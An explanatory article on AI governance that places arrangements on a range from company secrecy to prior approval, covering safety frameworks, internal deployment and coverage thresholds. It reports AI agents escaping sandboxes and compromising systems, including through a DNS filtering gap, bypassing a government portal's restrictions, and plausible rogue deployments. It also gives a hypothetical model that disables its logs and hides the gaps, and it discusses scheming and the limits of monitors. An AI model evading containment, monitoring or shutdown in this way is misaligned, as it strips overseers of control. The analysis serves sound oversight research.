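# AI governance from company secrecy to prior approval of AI projects

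## How to place a governance arrangement on the range

AI governance covers the rules, institutions and company practices through which people control the building and use of artificial intelligence. Much of it deals with ordinary products, such as software that sorts job applications. A smaller and newer part deals with frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A single frontier model can write text and computer code and analyse images. Few organisations can afford to build one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review of these systems, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

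The developer is the company or body that trains a model and decides on its use. Training adjusts the model's weights, an enormous set of numbers. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Release means making the model available outside the company. A developer can keep the weights on its own computers and offer access as a service, or it can publish them for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight.

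Arrangements for governing AI models range from complete company secrecy to a requirement that a government or the public consent before training begins. A good way to place an arrangement on this range is to follow one AI project from start to finish and ask what people outside the company can see and what they can stop. The arrangement's label is less reliable, because companies may find "voluntary" testing hard to refuse, and a law that sounds strict may leave every decision to them.

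### Five stages of a project

In the first stage, the plan, a developer decides how large a model to train and secures the money, data and computer chips. Outsiders can sometimes see the purchases. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the main phase of training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and an order of that size is hard to hide, though outsiders can learn little from it about what the model will be able to do. To stop a project this early, an outsider has to cut off something it needs. Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, would do this bluntly by halting the construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. A construction halt would still let a developer train in the data centers it already has.

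Training comes next, and things can already go wrong at this stage, though outsiders see very little of it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts a United Nations scientific panel's findings about OpenAI's internal training and security tests between May and July 2026. AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the traffic in May but understood it only after an audit in July. An authority that depended on the company's own reports would hardly have found out sooner, and a rule that applies only from release would not have covered these tests.

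The third stage, internal deployment, is the use of a model inside the company that built it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced systems will be used this way first. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how internal use differs from customer use. Staff may use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and the model may have permission to change code or launch new training runs. Customers, journalists and rivals see none of this, so regulators don't get the usual warning signs. At nuclear plants, by contrast, US inspectors work on site with live monitoring data.

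Outsiders instead get information secondhand. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires large developers to send a state office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. The office must keep the summaries confidential, and the law gives it no power to stop the internal use.

Training and internal deployment overlap, because developers keep adjusting a model while employees use it. A rule that applies from "deployment" onward may or may not cover that internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* found that "deploy" in legal texts can usually be read more broadly than public release. California chose the narrow meaning, under which a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party, and it deals with internal use in separate clauses. Anyone placing an arrangement on the range should check how it defines "deploy"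 before reading further.

Outsiders see the release stage best because users, researchers and journalists can all try the model. Developers in California must publish a transparency report by the time they release a model, and large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. An authority with the power of approval could block the release at this stage, but California has no such authority.

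After release, control over a model depends on who holds the weights. If only the developer holds them, it can watch for misuse and repair or withdraw the model, and a government can make it do so. *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) recounts that the US government revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable in June 2026, after the model had been released. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer cannot close a model again once it has released the weights. The developer also cannot see who uses an open-weight model or for what, and a repaired version helps only the people who choose to install it. Release is therefore the last point at which anyone can fully block an open-weight model.

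### Four questions

Four questions locate any arrangement: who knows, who can say no, at which stage, and whether the rule binds.

An auditor, an authority and the public can each know different things under the same arrangement. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed reports that the administration had told the government body that evaluates advanced models to stop publishing its findings on what they can do. Officials would then know as much as before, while everyone else would know less. Informing the government and informing the public therefore need separate entries.

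Rosenbacke and colleagues set a strict test for who can say no. The person must be able to stop the training or the deployment, not just recommend a stop, request a delay or publish a concern. By that test, they write, an outsider at most laboratories "can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything". They also want proof that somebody has used or tested the stop, or an admission that nobody has. Their banking example supports this requirement. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had voiced concerns for years, but it never used the strongest of those powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

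Two facts about timing help place an arrangement on the range: the earliest stage at which a refusal takes effect, and whether the power to refuse lasts beyond that stage. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let an outside supervisor block three actions: starting a training run above a stated amount of computing, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, and letting agents work outside a closed test environment. A supervisor who could block only releases would have had no authority over the agents in OpenAI's tests.

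An arrangement's place on the range depends on whether it is binding and what it requires. Many laws require developers to disclose information but not to wait before proceeding. The source of the duty also matters, because a company can drop a promise at will, a contract binds only those who signed it, and a statute binds every developer it covers. Where practice differs from the text, practice determines the placement. For example, the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a voluntary framework and disclaims any licensing requirement, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only".

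### The main positions

The table applies the four questions to eight common positions. Real arrangements often combine several of them.

| Position | Who outside the company knows | Who can say no | Stage | Does the rule bind? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secret development | No one | The developer | None | There is no rule |
| Voluntary disclosure | Whoever the developer chooses to tell | The developer | Mostly release | No |
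| Disclosure duty | The public or an authority, on listed subjects | The developer | Mostly release, sometimes earlier | Yes, as to telling |
| Audit | The auditor, and others through its findings | The developer, unless a contract or law gives the auditor a stop | Wherever the auditor has access | Depends on the contract or law |
| Notice period | An authority, for a fixed time | The developer, unless the authority may also refuse | Shortly before release | Varies |
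| Approval of release | An authority | The authority | Release | Yes |
| Approval of training | An authority | The authority | Before training | Yes |
| Prohibition until consent | Whoever must consent | Whoever must consent | From the plan onward | Yes |

Under secret development, outsiders learn that a model exists only if and when the developer chooses to mention it. Voluntary disclosure lets the developer decide what to report and when, and California's legislators found in 2025 that not all developers were reporting enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public. A disclosure duty sets the subjects and deadlines but doesn't restrict the project itself. An audit lets an independent party check the developer's claims against information that the public cannot see. A notice period gives an authority time with the model, which under the White House order means up to 30 days before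 the developer plans to give other trusted partners access. Approval of release resembles the control of medicines, where a company may not sell a drug until it has passed testing. Approval of training requires a decision before there is a model for anyone to steal, leak or misuse.

Under prohibition until consent, a project is unlawful by default unless somebody lifts the ban. A public statement from the Future of Life Institute, with more than 71,000 signatures, calls for a ban on superintelligence (AI that outperforms people across most intellectual tasks) until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would ban superintelligence outright and would pause other advanced development until a new federal regulator has rules and a review process in place.

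The table's order is based on a ranking in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written when almost none of these rules existed. The lowest level was self-regulation and voluntary certification. The next was binding standards, with a supervisor who could publicly name offenders, fine them or bar them from the market. The highest was licensing, first for wide deployment and possibly for development as well. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities, and they worried that early rules would reflect a poor understanding of the technology and become hard to change. They treated disclosure separately from this ranking, as a way for regulators to see what developers were doing.

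### Knowledge and authority are two dimensions

Arrangements further down the table give outsiders more power over the project, but not always more knowledge of it. A developer that voluntarily publishes its test results may leave the public better informed than an agency that approves every release in private.

Some arrangements give an assessor plenty of knowledge but no authority. In February and March 2026, four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examine their most capable internal models and a good deal of confidential information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, though not ones that could withstand serious countermeasures. Despite the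 seriousness of this finding, METR's only recourse was to publish it. Any of the companies could have left the exercise silently before approving the use of its information, and all of them could redact what they had shared.

A regulator can also have authority without knowledge. Under a US federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, regulators could demand a developer's code, data and weights. But they would first have to know which company to ask, and if a model were used only internally, they would have no reason to ask anyone. Kwon and Casper, who examined the bill, call this a circular problem, in which "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel".

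A government can also know a great deal, hold a veto and tell the public nothing. The American framework of 2026 comes close, because the White House had not released the text it finalized in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, outside researchers can inspect the model directly and compare it with the developer's claims, which is more than most audits allow. But the developer alone decides whether to publish, and nobody can undo the release.

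An arrangement needs a position on both dimensions, because a high position on one does not make up for a low one on the other. The two do influence each other. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, lists monitoring and enforcement separately from the choice between private leadership and shared control, but warns that such dimensions are heavily entangled. Kwon and Casper observe that companies often make real improvements once a problem becomes visible. Still, a company that improves its model under public pressure has made the decision itself, and next time it may decide otherwise. An authority without good information can only approve everything or refuse blindly.

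### One developer under three arrangements

Suppose a company called Thornbury decides in January to build a frontier model. It trains the model from March to June, employees start using it in July, and the company plans to offer it as a hosted service in October. In August, engineers discover that the model, while working on Thornbury's code, has several times switched off the logs of its actions and disguised the gaps.

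The first case is a disclosure duty like California's, assuming Thornbury is large enough for the whole law to apply. If the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, Thornbury must report it to the state office within 15 days. Thornbury itself initially judges whether the risk meets that threshold. The public does not see the report, which is exempt from public records law, but receives a summary of the risk assessments along with the model in October. At every stage, only Thornbury can decide not to proceed. It must report and publish truthfully, but it may lawfully release the model without fixing the fault.

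If a secret veto replaces the duty, a security agency examines the model for 30 days in September and may forbid its release, but publishes neither its criteria nor its decisions. The agency knows whatever its tests reveal, which may or may not include what happened with the logs. Its veto is binding but applies only to release, so employees keep using the model throughout. If October passes without a launch, customers cannot tell whether the agency refused or Thornbury was running late.

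Under the third arrangement, Thornbury may not begin training until the authority consents. Thornbury applies in January, and the authority publishes the application and hears objections. Outsiders therefore learn of the project and have authority over it from the planning stage, and the rule is binding. This is formally the strictest of the three arrangements, but the authority has to decide in January about a model that does not exist yet, based on forecasts and Thornbury's record with earlier models. Once it has consented, it has no power over the discovery in August unless the consent came with a duty to report such incidents and a power to suspend the work.

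## Judging a company that decides alone and in private

Under secret development and voluntary disclosure, the first two positions on the range, the developer alone decides whether a project goes ahead. But most large developers have written rules for themselves, usually in a document called a safety framework. The framework describes the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the precautions the company promises to take before it trains or releases a model that has them. The company can change these rules, so judging it requires looking at what it does when following them becomes expensive.

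### From threshold to decision

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a useful example because events in 2026 tested much of it. It starts with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability in a dangerous field such as cyberattack. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the risks. For a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold, it also promises safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In cybersecurity, OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The thresholds have no effect until somebody concludes that a model has crossed one, and they don't cover dangers that nobody foresaw.

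A company's staff test its models. A bad result gives the company a reason to stop, but a good result is weaker evidence because testers mostly find the problems they look for. In July 2026 OpenAI described a new model whose failures appeared in internal use after tests had missed them. Earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, but this one often kept looking for a way out. OpenAI paused access to the model and later restored some access.

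The third step is safeguards, which include monitors, limits on network access, and training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Safeguards are the only step that physically blocks anything, since a working network barrier stops a model even when no manager is paying attention. But they block particular actions and leave the project running. In practice, a company using a framework like OpenAI's ends up asking whether its safeguards are good enough instead of whether it should build the model, and it can nearly always resolve that question by adding more safeguards.

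OpenAI's Astra model went through this process. On August 7, 2026, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that it was slowing development and pausing internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on September 1, the company's first for any model. By September 11 it had launched Astra. The framework may have forced five weeks of security work that would not otherwise have happened, or it may let a company release a model despite giving it the company's own most alarming rating. The answer depends on how good the safeguards were, and outsiders have little means of checking. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) had already complained that the public had only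 OpenAI's word to rely on for an earlier model.

In the last steps of OpenAI's process, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. A committee of the board oversees the decision. The advisory group therefore can't block anything itself; that power belongs to the executives.

On paper, a board can overrule or dismiss executives. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which had unusually strong legal powers because a nonprofit controlled the company, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave. Within five days the company had agreed to reinstate Altman and replace three of the four directors who had voted against him. The dispute was over Altman's candor with the board, so it is weak evidence of how directors would handle a dangerous model. But it suggests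 that a board may be unable to use its strongest power when employees and investors side with the executive.

Anthropic tried to address this problem with a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. The trust can choose a majority of Anthropic's directors, but it does not approve models. Ethics boards usually have even less power. In March 2019, Google announced an outside council on AI that could only give advice, then dissolved it nine days later after employees protested against one of its members.

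### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

The best recent evidence that a company can restrain itself comes from OpenAI, which twice stopped training its strongest models after its agents got out of their test environments.

The first pause followed the compromise of Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. When OpenAI announced these measures on August 18, its largest planned run was still on hold.

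OpenAI also admitted that it had concentrated its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest and had not watched every run in which a model used tools. Under the new system, automated detectors are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting something worrying. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and if they can't, they must pause the work. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. The detectors partly rely on the model's written reasoning, and Fortune (2026) pointed to research, some of it from Anthropic, showing that such reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real goals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions.

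An incident tested these rules a month later. On September 20, a research model that OpenAI thought it had confined to an offline copy of the web found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and used it to ask an outside chatbot for help with its task. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and staff needed about two and a half more hours to end the run by hand. Detection worked much better than the August target, but stopping the run took far longer than the August rule allowed.

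OpenAI abandoned that run and suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until October 1. According to its incident report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company had a safety case for the run, meaning a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would notice if it did. The model could reach the internet, and when it did, the monitors noticed, but this did not stop the run.

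OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, is the fullest account of the new system. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* summarizes it: a model and its safeguards must now pass one safety review before moving from research to employee use, and another before release. Teams of OpenAI's own models keep trying to break out of the research environment. A central "Control Room" can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Frontier research models are also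 cut off whenever the Control Room becomes unavailable, so a failure of the off switch should now stop a run, whereas in September it let one continue. OpenAI said it had held back several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because they needed more time to meet its standards.

OpenAI did more than write a policy, since it accepted delays and published an embarrassing timeline of its own failure. Still, both pauses came after an escape, and OpenAI alone decided when it had enough evidence to resume. Outsiders also cannot easily judge how much the company gave up by pausing. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. It might therefore have had other uses for the chips that a pause freed from training.

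### The case for secrecy

Companies have four main reasons for keeping their work private, and some of them are better than critics allow.

Protecting trade secrets is the most familiar reason for company secrecy. A developer spends heavily to find out which training methods work, and a rival who reads a good description can skip most of the failed experiments. If every developer had to publish its methods, each would have less reason to pay for finding new ones. This is a reason to keep training methods secret, but it doesn't obviously apply to test results, incident reports or the name of the person who approved a release, which outsiders most need to judge safety.

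The second reason is the risk of theft. A thief who copies a model's weights can strip out its safeguards, and the developer can't get the copy back. Every outside inspector with access is another person a spy could bribe or hack, and a detailed public account of a company's defenses would help an attacker plan. The risk of theft strongly supports restricting access to weights and security plans, but only weakly supports hiding that a model exists or that employees are using it.

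Some findings are also dangerous in themselves. If testers work out how to get a model to design a pathogen, their full report is partly a set of instructions. Cryptographic weaknesses pose the same problem, and in December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to those their models had found. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, by the safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes "targeted transparency" for such cases. A company would share a model's capabilities, test results and safety measures with cleared employees and the relevant government agencies, without publishing them. A company should limit who learns of a dangerous finding, but the danger rarely justifies telling nobody outside.

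The fourth reason, speed and expertise, is probably the strongest. The people who built a model know it best, and they are watching when something goes wrong. No regulator would have acknowledged the September alert within three minutes. Companies can also change their rules faster than legislatures can change laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal duties, notes that the company's voluntary framework sometimes goes further than the law and doesn't depend on legal thresholds for computing power. Even so, outsiders can set the conditions for a stop in advance and let the company's engineers carry it out.

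### Conflict of interest, racing and power

The executives who decide whether a model is safe enough to release also gain from releasing it, and if they are wrong, much of the harm falls on other people. The same conflict affects what a company tells outsiders. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, and TechSpot reports that the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached individual patient records. Under the November rules, employees can propose that the company disclose an incident, and disputes go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is also part of the company.

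Competition makes the conflict worse, because a developer that pauses alone may fall behind. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to announce any such change and to keep its protections stronger than the rival's. In September 2026 Altman discussed a joint voluntary pause with rival laboratories, but Siddiqui noted that agreement might be hard to reach. There are also legal obstacles. According to TechSpot, calls for slower development by Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit.

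The companies don't claim to have solved this. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that controlling the pace of development will take both collective action by the laboratories and government measures "that shift incentives". This is a significant concession from the developer with the best recent record of pausing. OpenAI's two pauses lasted only weeks, though a defender of self-governance could note that it made them with no agreement in place. No company has tried holding back for a year while its rivals carried on, so it is unknown whether any would.

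*AI Behind Closed Doors* also argues that the most valuable use of a very capable model may be AI research, because AI researchers are among a developer's scarcest and most expensive workers. A company whose models improve its next models pulls further ahead, which gives it a reason to keep its best systems to itself. With fewer releases, the public would lose its main source of information just as the company gained unusual economic and perhaps political power. Apollo's researchers also worry about "scheming" models, which covertly pursue goals their developers didn't intend. A scheming model that did AI research could influence later systems, and nobody outside the company would be in a position to notice.

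Companies have not stopped releasing their strong models since Apollo published this forecast in 2025. OpenAI released two major versions of Astra between September and November 2026. But the forecast was correct that internal systems can cause harm outside the company before any release, as happened to Hugging Face.

### Why laws triggered by release miss internal use

Lawmakers prefer to attach duties to a model's release because a release is easy to see. It has a date, a product name and customers who can complain. A model that only employees use may never trigger such a duty, however capable it is.

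A broad reading of "deploy" would close much of this gap, and some of the more than 20 American and European texts that Apollo's researchers examined cover internal use explicitly. But the broad reading won't protect anyone until an authority adopts it, and a company's lawyers will usually prefer the narrower one.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, by Kwon and Casper, finds the same ambiguity of scope and two further problems. The first is the regulator's ignorance, the circular problem described in the previous section. The second is that many rules call for an assessment at a particular moment, while internal systems change all the time. Suppose Thornbury, the invented company from that section, assesses its model in July, when employees first get access. In August it lets the model edit the company's code, and in September it trains the model further. The July assessment then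 describes a system that nobody is using any more. A released model is easier to handle because a regulator can usually tie an assessment to its version number.

Extending the law to internal use also has a drawback. Researchers try out many versions of a model, and a duty to assess each one would slow ordinary experiments and overload the regulator with paperwork. Apollo's researchers limit their proposals to the most advanced general-purpose systems largely for this reason. They also point out that other industries cope with such laws. Rules on dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides restrict who may handle a substance inside an organisation, and for what purpose, well before anyone sells it.

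The recommendations for AI companies include tests for scheming before internal use begins, and limits on which employees can use a model and how. One internal team would monitor the use and a separate board would rule on it. The company would also write a system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks, before employees got access, and would draw up emergency plans with governments. OpenAI's review before employee use partly meets these recommendations. However, they are addressed to the companies, so only the developer could still block a model's internal use.

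### How well companies keep promises and disclose

In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as testing models before release and protecting model weights. Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored what each of the 16 companies had made public, using a detailed rubric based on the commitments. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

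The researchers could score only public evidence, so a company with excellent security that it never described would get the same zero as a company with none. Some silence about security is reasonable given the risk of theft, but the companies had made the public a promise it could not check, and such a promise is worth little as governance. Company self-assessments don't solve this problem. Before the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) published an update on its commitments from two earlier summits, but it described its own progress, with no outside scorer.

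The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, measures disclosure more broadly, scoring developers on 100 indicators that range from training data to a model's effects after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Some of the fall is probably due to changes in the index, which used new indicators and included companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time. Even so, 40 is a poor average for companies that mostly say they value openness, and IBM's score makes it hard to argue that companies must disclose so little to protect their commercial secrets.

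In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, outside experts grade companies on their safety practices and openness. The December 2025 edition assessed eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, including Meta and xAI, got a D or slightly worse. No company scored above a D on "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI that is at least as capable as people. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and a different sponsor might have chosen gentler indicators. The grades also predate OpenAI's pauses. The ranking is more informative than the letter grades because it shows how far apart companies are when no law holds them to a common standard.

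### Signs of working self-governance

Outsiders can't observe a decision made in private, but a company that really governs itself leaves evidence they can examine. The best evidence is a dated case in which the company stopped work even though stopping hurt it. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for proof that somebody has used or tested the power to say no, and OpenAI can point to two pauses and a list of delayed models. Its failed shutdown is also useful evidence, because a company that has never reported a failed safeguard has either been very lucky or isn't looking for failures.

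If a safety committee can only make recommendations, the company could also publish how often the committee advised against going ahead and how often executives overruled it. A committee that has never objected to anything probably isn't doing much. Outsiders can compare old versions of the framework too, especially to check whether the company loosened a threshold shortly before one of its models would have crossed it.

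It also matters who discloses an incident. OpenAI itself reported the September escape within about a week. But the research group Transluce reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into a US Education Department website, and OpenAI had not confirmed the incident when TechSpot covered it. Employees are often the first to know of such incidents, so it matters a great deal whether they can safely take a concern outside the company.

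Vague language is a bad sign. OpenAI writes in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a voluntary disclosure, that it conducts "a holistic assessment of potential risks" before deployment, a claim nobody could prove false. The promise to stop a model's output within 35 seconds is much better, because a test could disprove it.

Finally, an outsider can compare what a company announces with what it then does. Altman said he would give outside safety researchers "employee level" access to OpenAI. When the pilot program appeared in November 2026, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found it much more restrictive than that.

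## Deciding which developers and models a rule covers

A company chooses which models its own safety framework covers, but a government that wants to bind companies has to specify which developers and models its rule covers. It usually does this with a coverage threshold, a cutoff on a measure such as computing power or revenue that determines whether the rule applies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats thresholds as compromises, because lawmakers care about risk, which rises gradually and is hard to measure, but have to set a sharp cutoff on something they can measure.

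### Five ways to draw the line

| Line | Who measures it | When anyone can know it | How a developer can get around it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training computation | The developer, from its own records | Roughly before training, exactly afterwards | Under-report, or split the work into separate runs |
| Measured capability | The developer, an outside tester or an agency | After training, or partway through | Train the model to score low, or test it half-heartedly |
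| Revenue or spending | Accountants | Revenue after the year ends, spending as the bills arrive | Sell nothing, or move costs to another company |
| Intended use | The seller, by declaring it | When the product goes on sale | Disclaim the regulated use |
| Named list | The authority that writes the list | On the day of listing | Bring out a new version |

Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and the planned length of the run, so an authority can use it before the model exists. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers developers that have only started training, if they intend to use enough computing power. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that none of the three jurisdictions it examined could independently check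 the figure a developer reports, or discover a run that a developer had left out.

Measured capability is closer to what lawmakers worry about, but nobody can test a model before it exists, so a capability test can't decide who needs permission to begin training. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count a general-purpose system as frontier AI if it trails the best ones by a year at most. They concede that the number of systems in scope would vary with the pace of progress. They also note that a model trained on specialised data could be dangerous in one field while scoring poorly on general tests.

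Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed comparing developers this way in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own figures in reply, but pointed out that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later. Two models with similar loss can therefore differ a lot in capability, and a limit on loss would treat them alike. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

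Revenue thresholds mostly serve to spare small companies. California, New York and Illinois all reserve their heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. New York also counts the revenue of affiliates, so a developer can't avoid these duties by moving its sales to a sister company. But a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing falls below the threshold, however capable its models are. New York's duty to report on the risks of internal use applies only above the threshold, so it would not cover a laboratory that kept all its models for internal use. A spending test would cover that laboratory. New York originally had one, set at $100 million in total computing costs, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The legislature then replaced it with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York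 Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

Basing a rule's coverage on intended use works well where the harm depends on the setting. The law firm ZwillGen mentions state bills on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. Intended use is a poor test for frontier models, because a general-purpose model has no single intended use and people who plan to use it for crime won't say so.

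A named list leaves no doubt about who is covered. The order that took Anthropic's Fable offline in June 2026 applied export controls to two named models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. But an authority can only list models it knows about, and it should be able to explain why a rival's model isn't listed. Five Democratic senators questioned the basis for the restrictions on Anthropic.

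### The 10^26 threshold and the classified benchmark

The best-known threshold is 10^26 operations used in training. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 brought it into American policy in October 2023 by requiring developers to report training above that level. The threshold didn't mark a point at which models were known to become dangerous. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models, noted that no model had yet passed it.

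President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but three states adopted its threshold of 10^26. California's law has used it since January 1, 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws will from January 1, 2027. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold and presumes that a model above 10^25 poses systemic risk. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) says that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 today, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

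*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends the threshold by arguing that the burden is light, since only a few companies can manage a training run of that size, and only once or twice a year. People who want stricter rules disagree on the number. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements, in which outright bans begin anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

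The White House order of June 2026 tells agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities instead of setting a compute threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to count as a "covered frontier model" for the order's voluntary review. This would catch a model that was trained with little compute but was unusually good at hacking, which a threshold of 10^26 operations would miss. Keeping the test secret also makes it hard to train for. But a company can work out whether it will cross 10^26 before it buys any chips, whereas under the order it has to ask the government. Outsiders can't check whether the NSA treats two companies alike. The test also covers only cyber abilities, so it would miss a model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking.

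### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

Suppose Thornbury, the invented developer from earlier sections, trains a model with slightly more than 10^26 operations, so the state laws cover it. Researchers everywhere keep finding better data and training methods, and the computation needed for the same capability falls threefold a year. Three years later the requirement is

10^26 ÷ 3^3 = 10^26 ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 operations.

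A newcomer could then match Thornbury's model with under 4% of the computation. Neither the state thresholds nor the European one would catch it.

Threefold a year is a reasonable middle figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates that the computation needed halves every six to eight months, or falls roughly three- to fourfold a year. Newer estimates vary much more. In February 2026, Anson Ho, writing in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, guessed about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, September 2026) reported much slower gains. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12.0 and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7, for a combined reduction of about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold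 a year.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tests individual innovations behind an estimated 22,000-fold algorithmic improvement between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, they explain less than a tenfold gain. Much of the rest seems to appear only in large training runs. Ho derives a rate of 2.23-fold a year from this work.

| Yearly fall in computation | Basis | Needed after three years, starting from 10^26 | Time for a 10^27 model to fall to 10^26 |
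| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.9-fold | Patel and Han | 1.5 × 10^25 | 3.6 years |
| 2.23-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, via Epoch AI | 9.0 × 10^24 | 2.9 years |
| 3-fold | Middle figure | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1 year |

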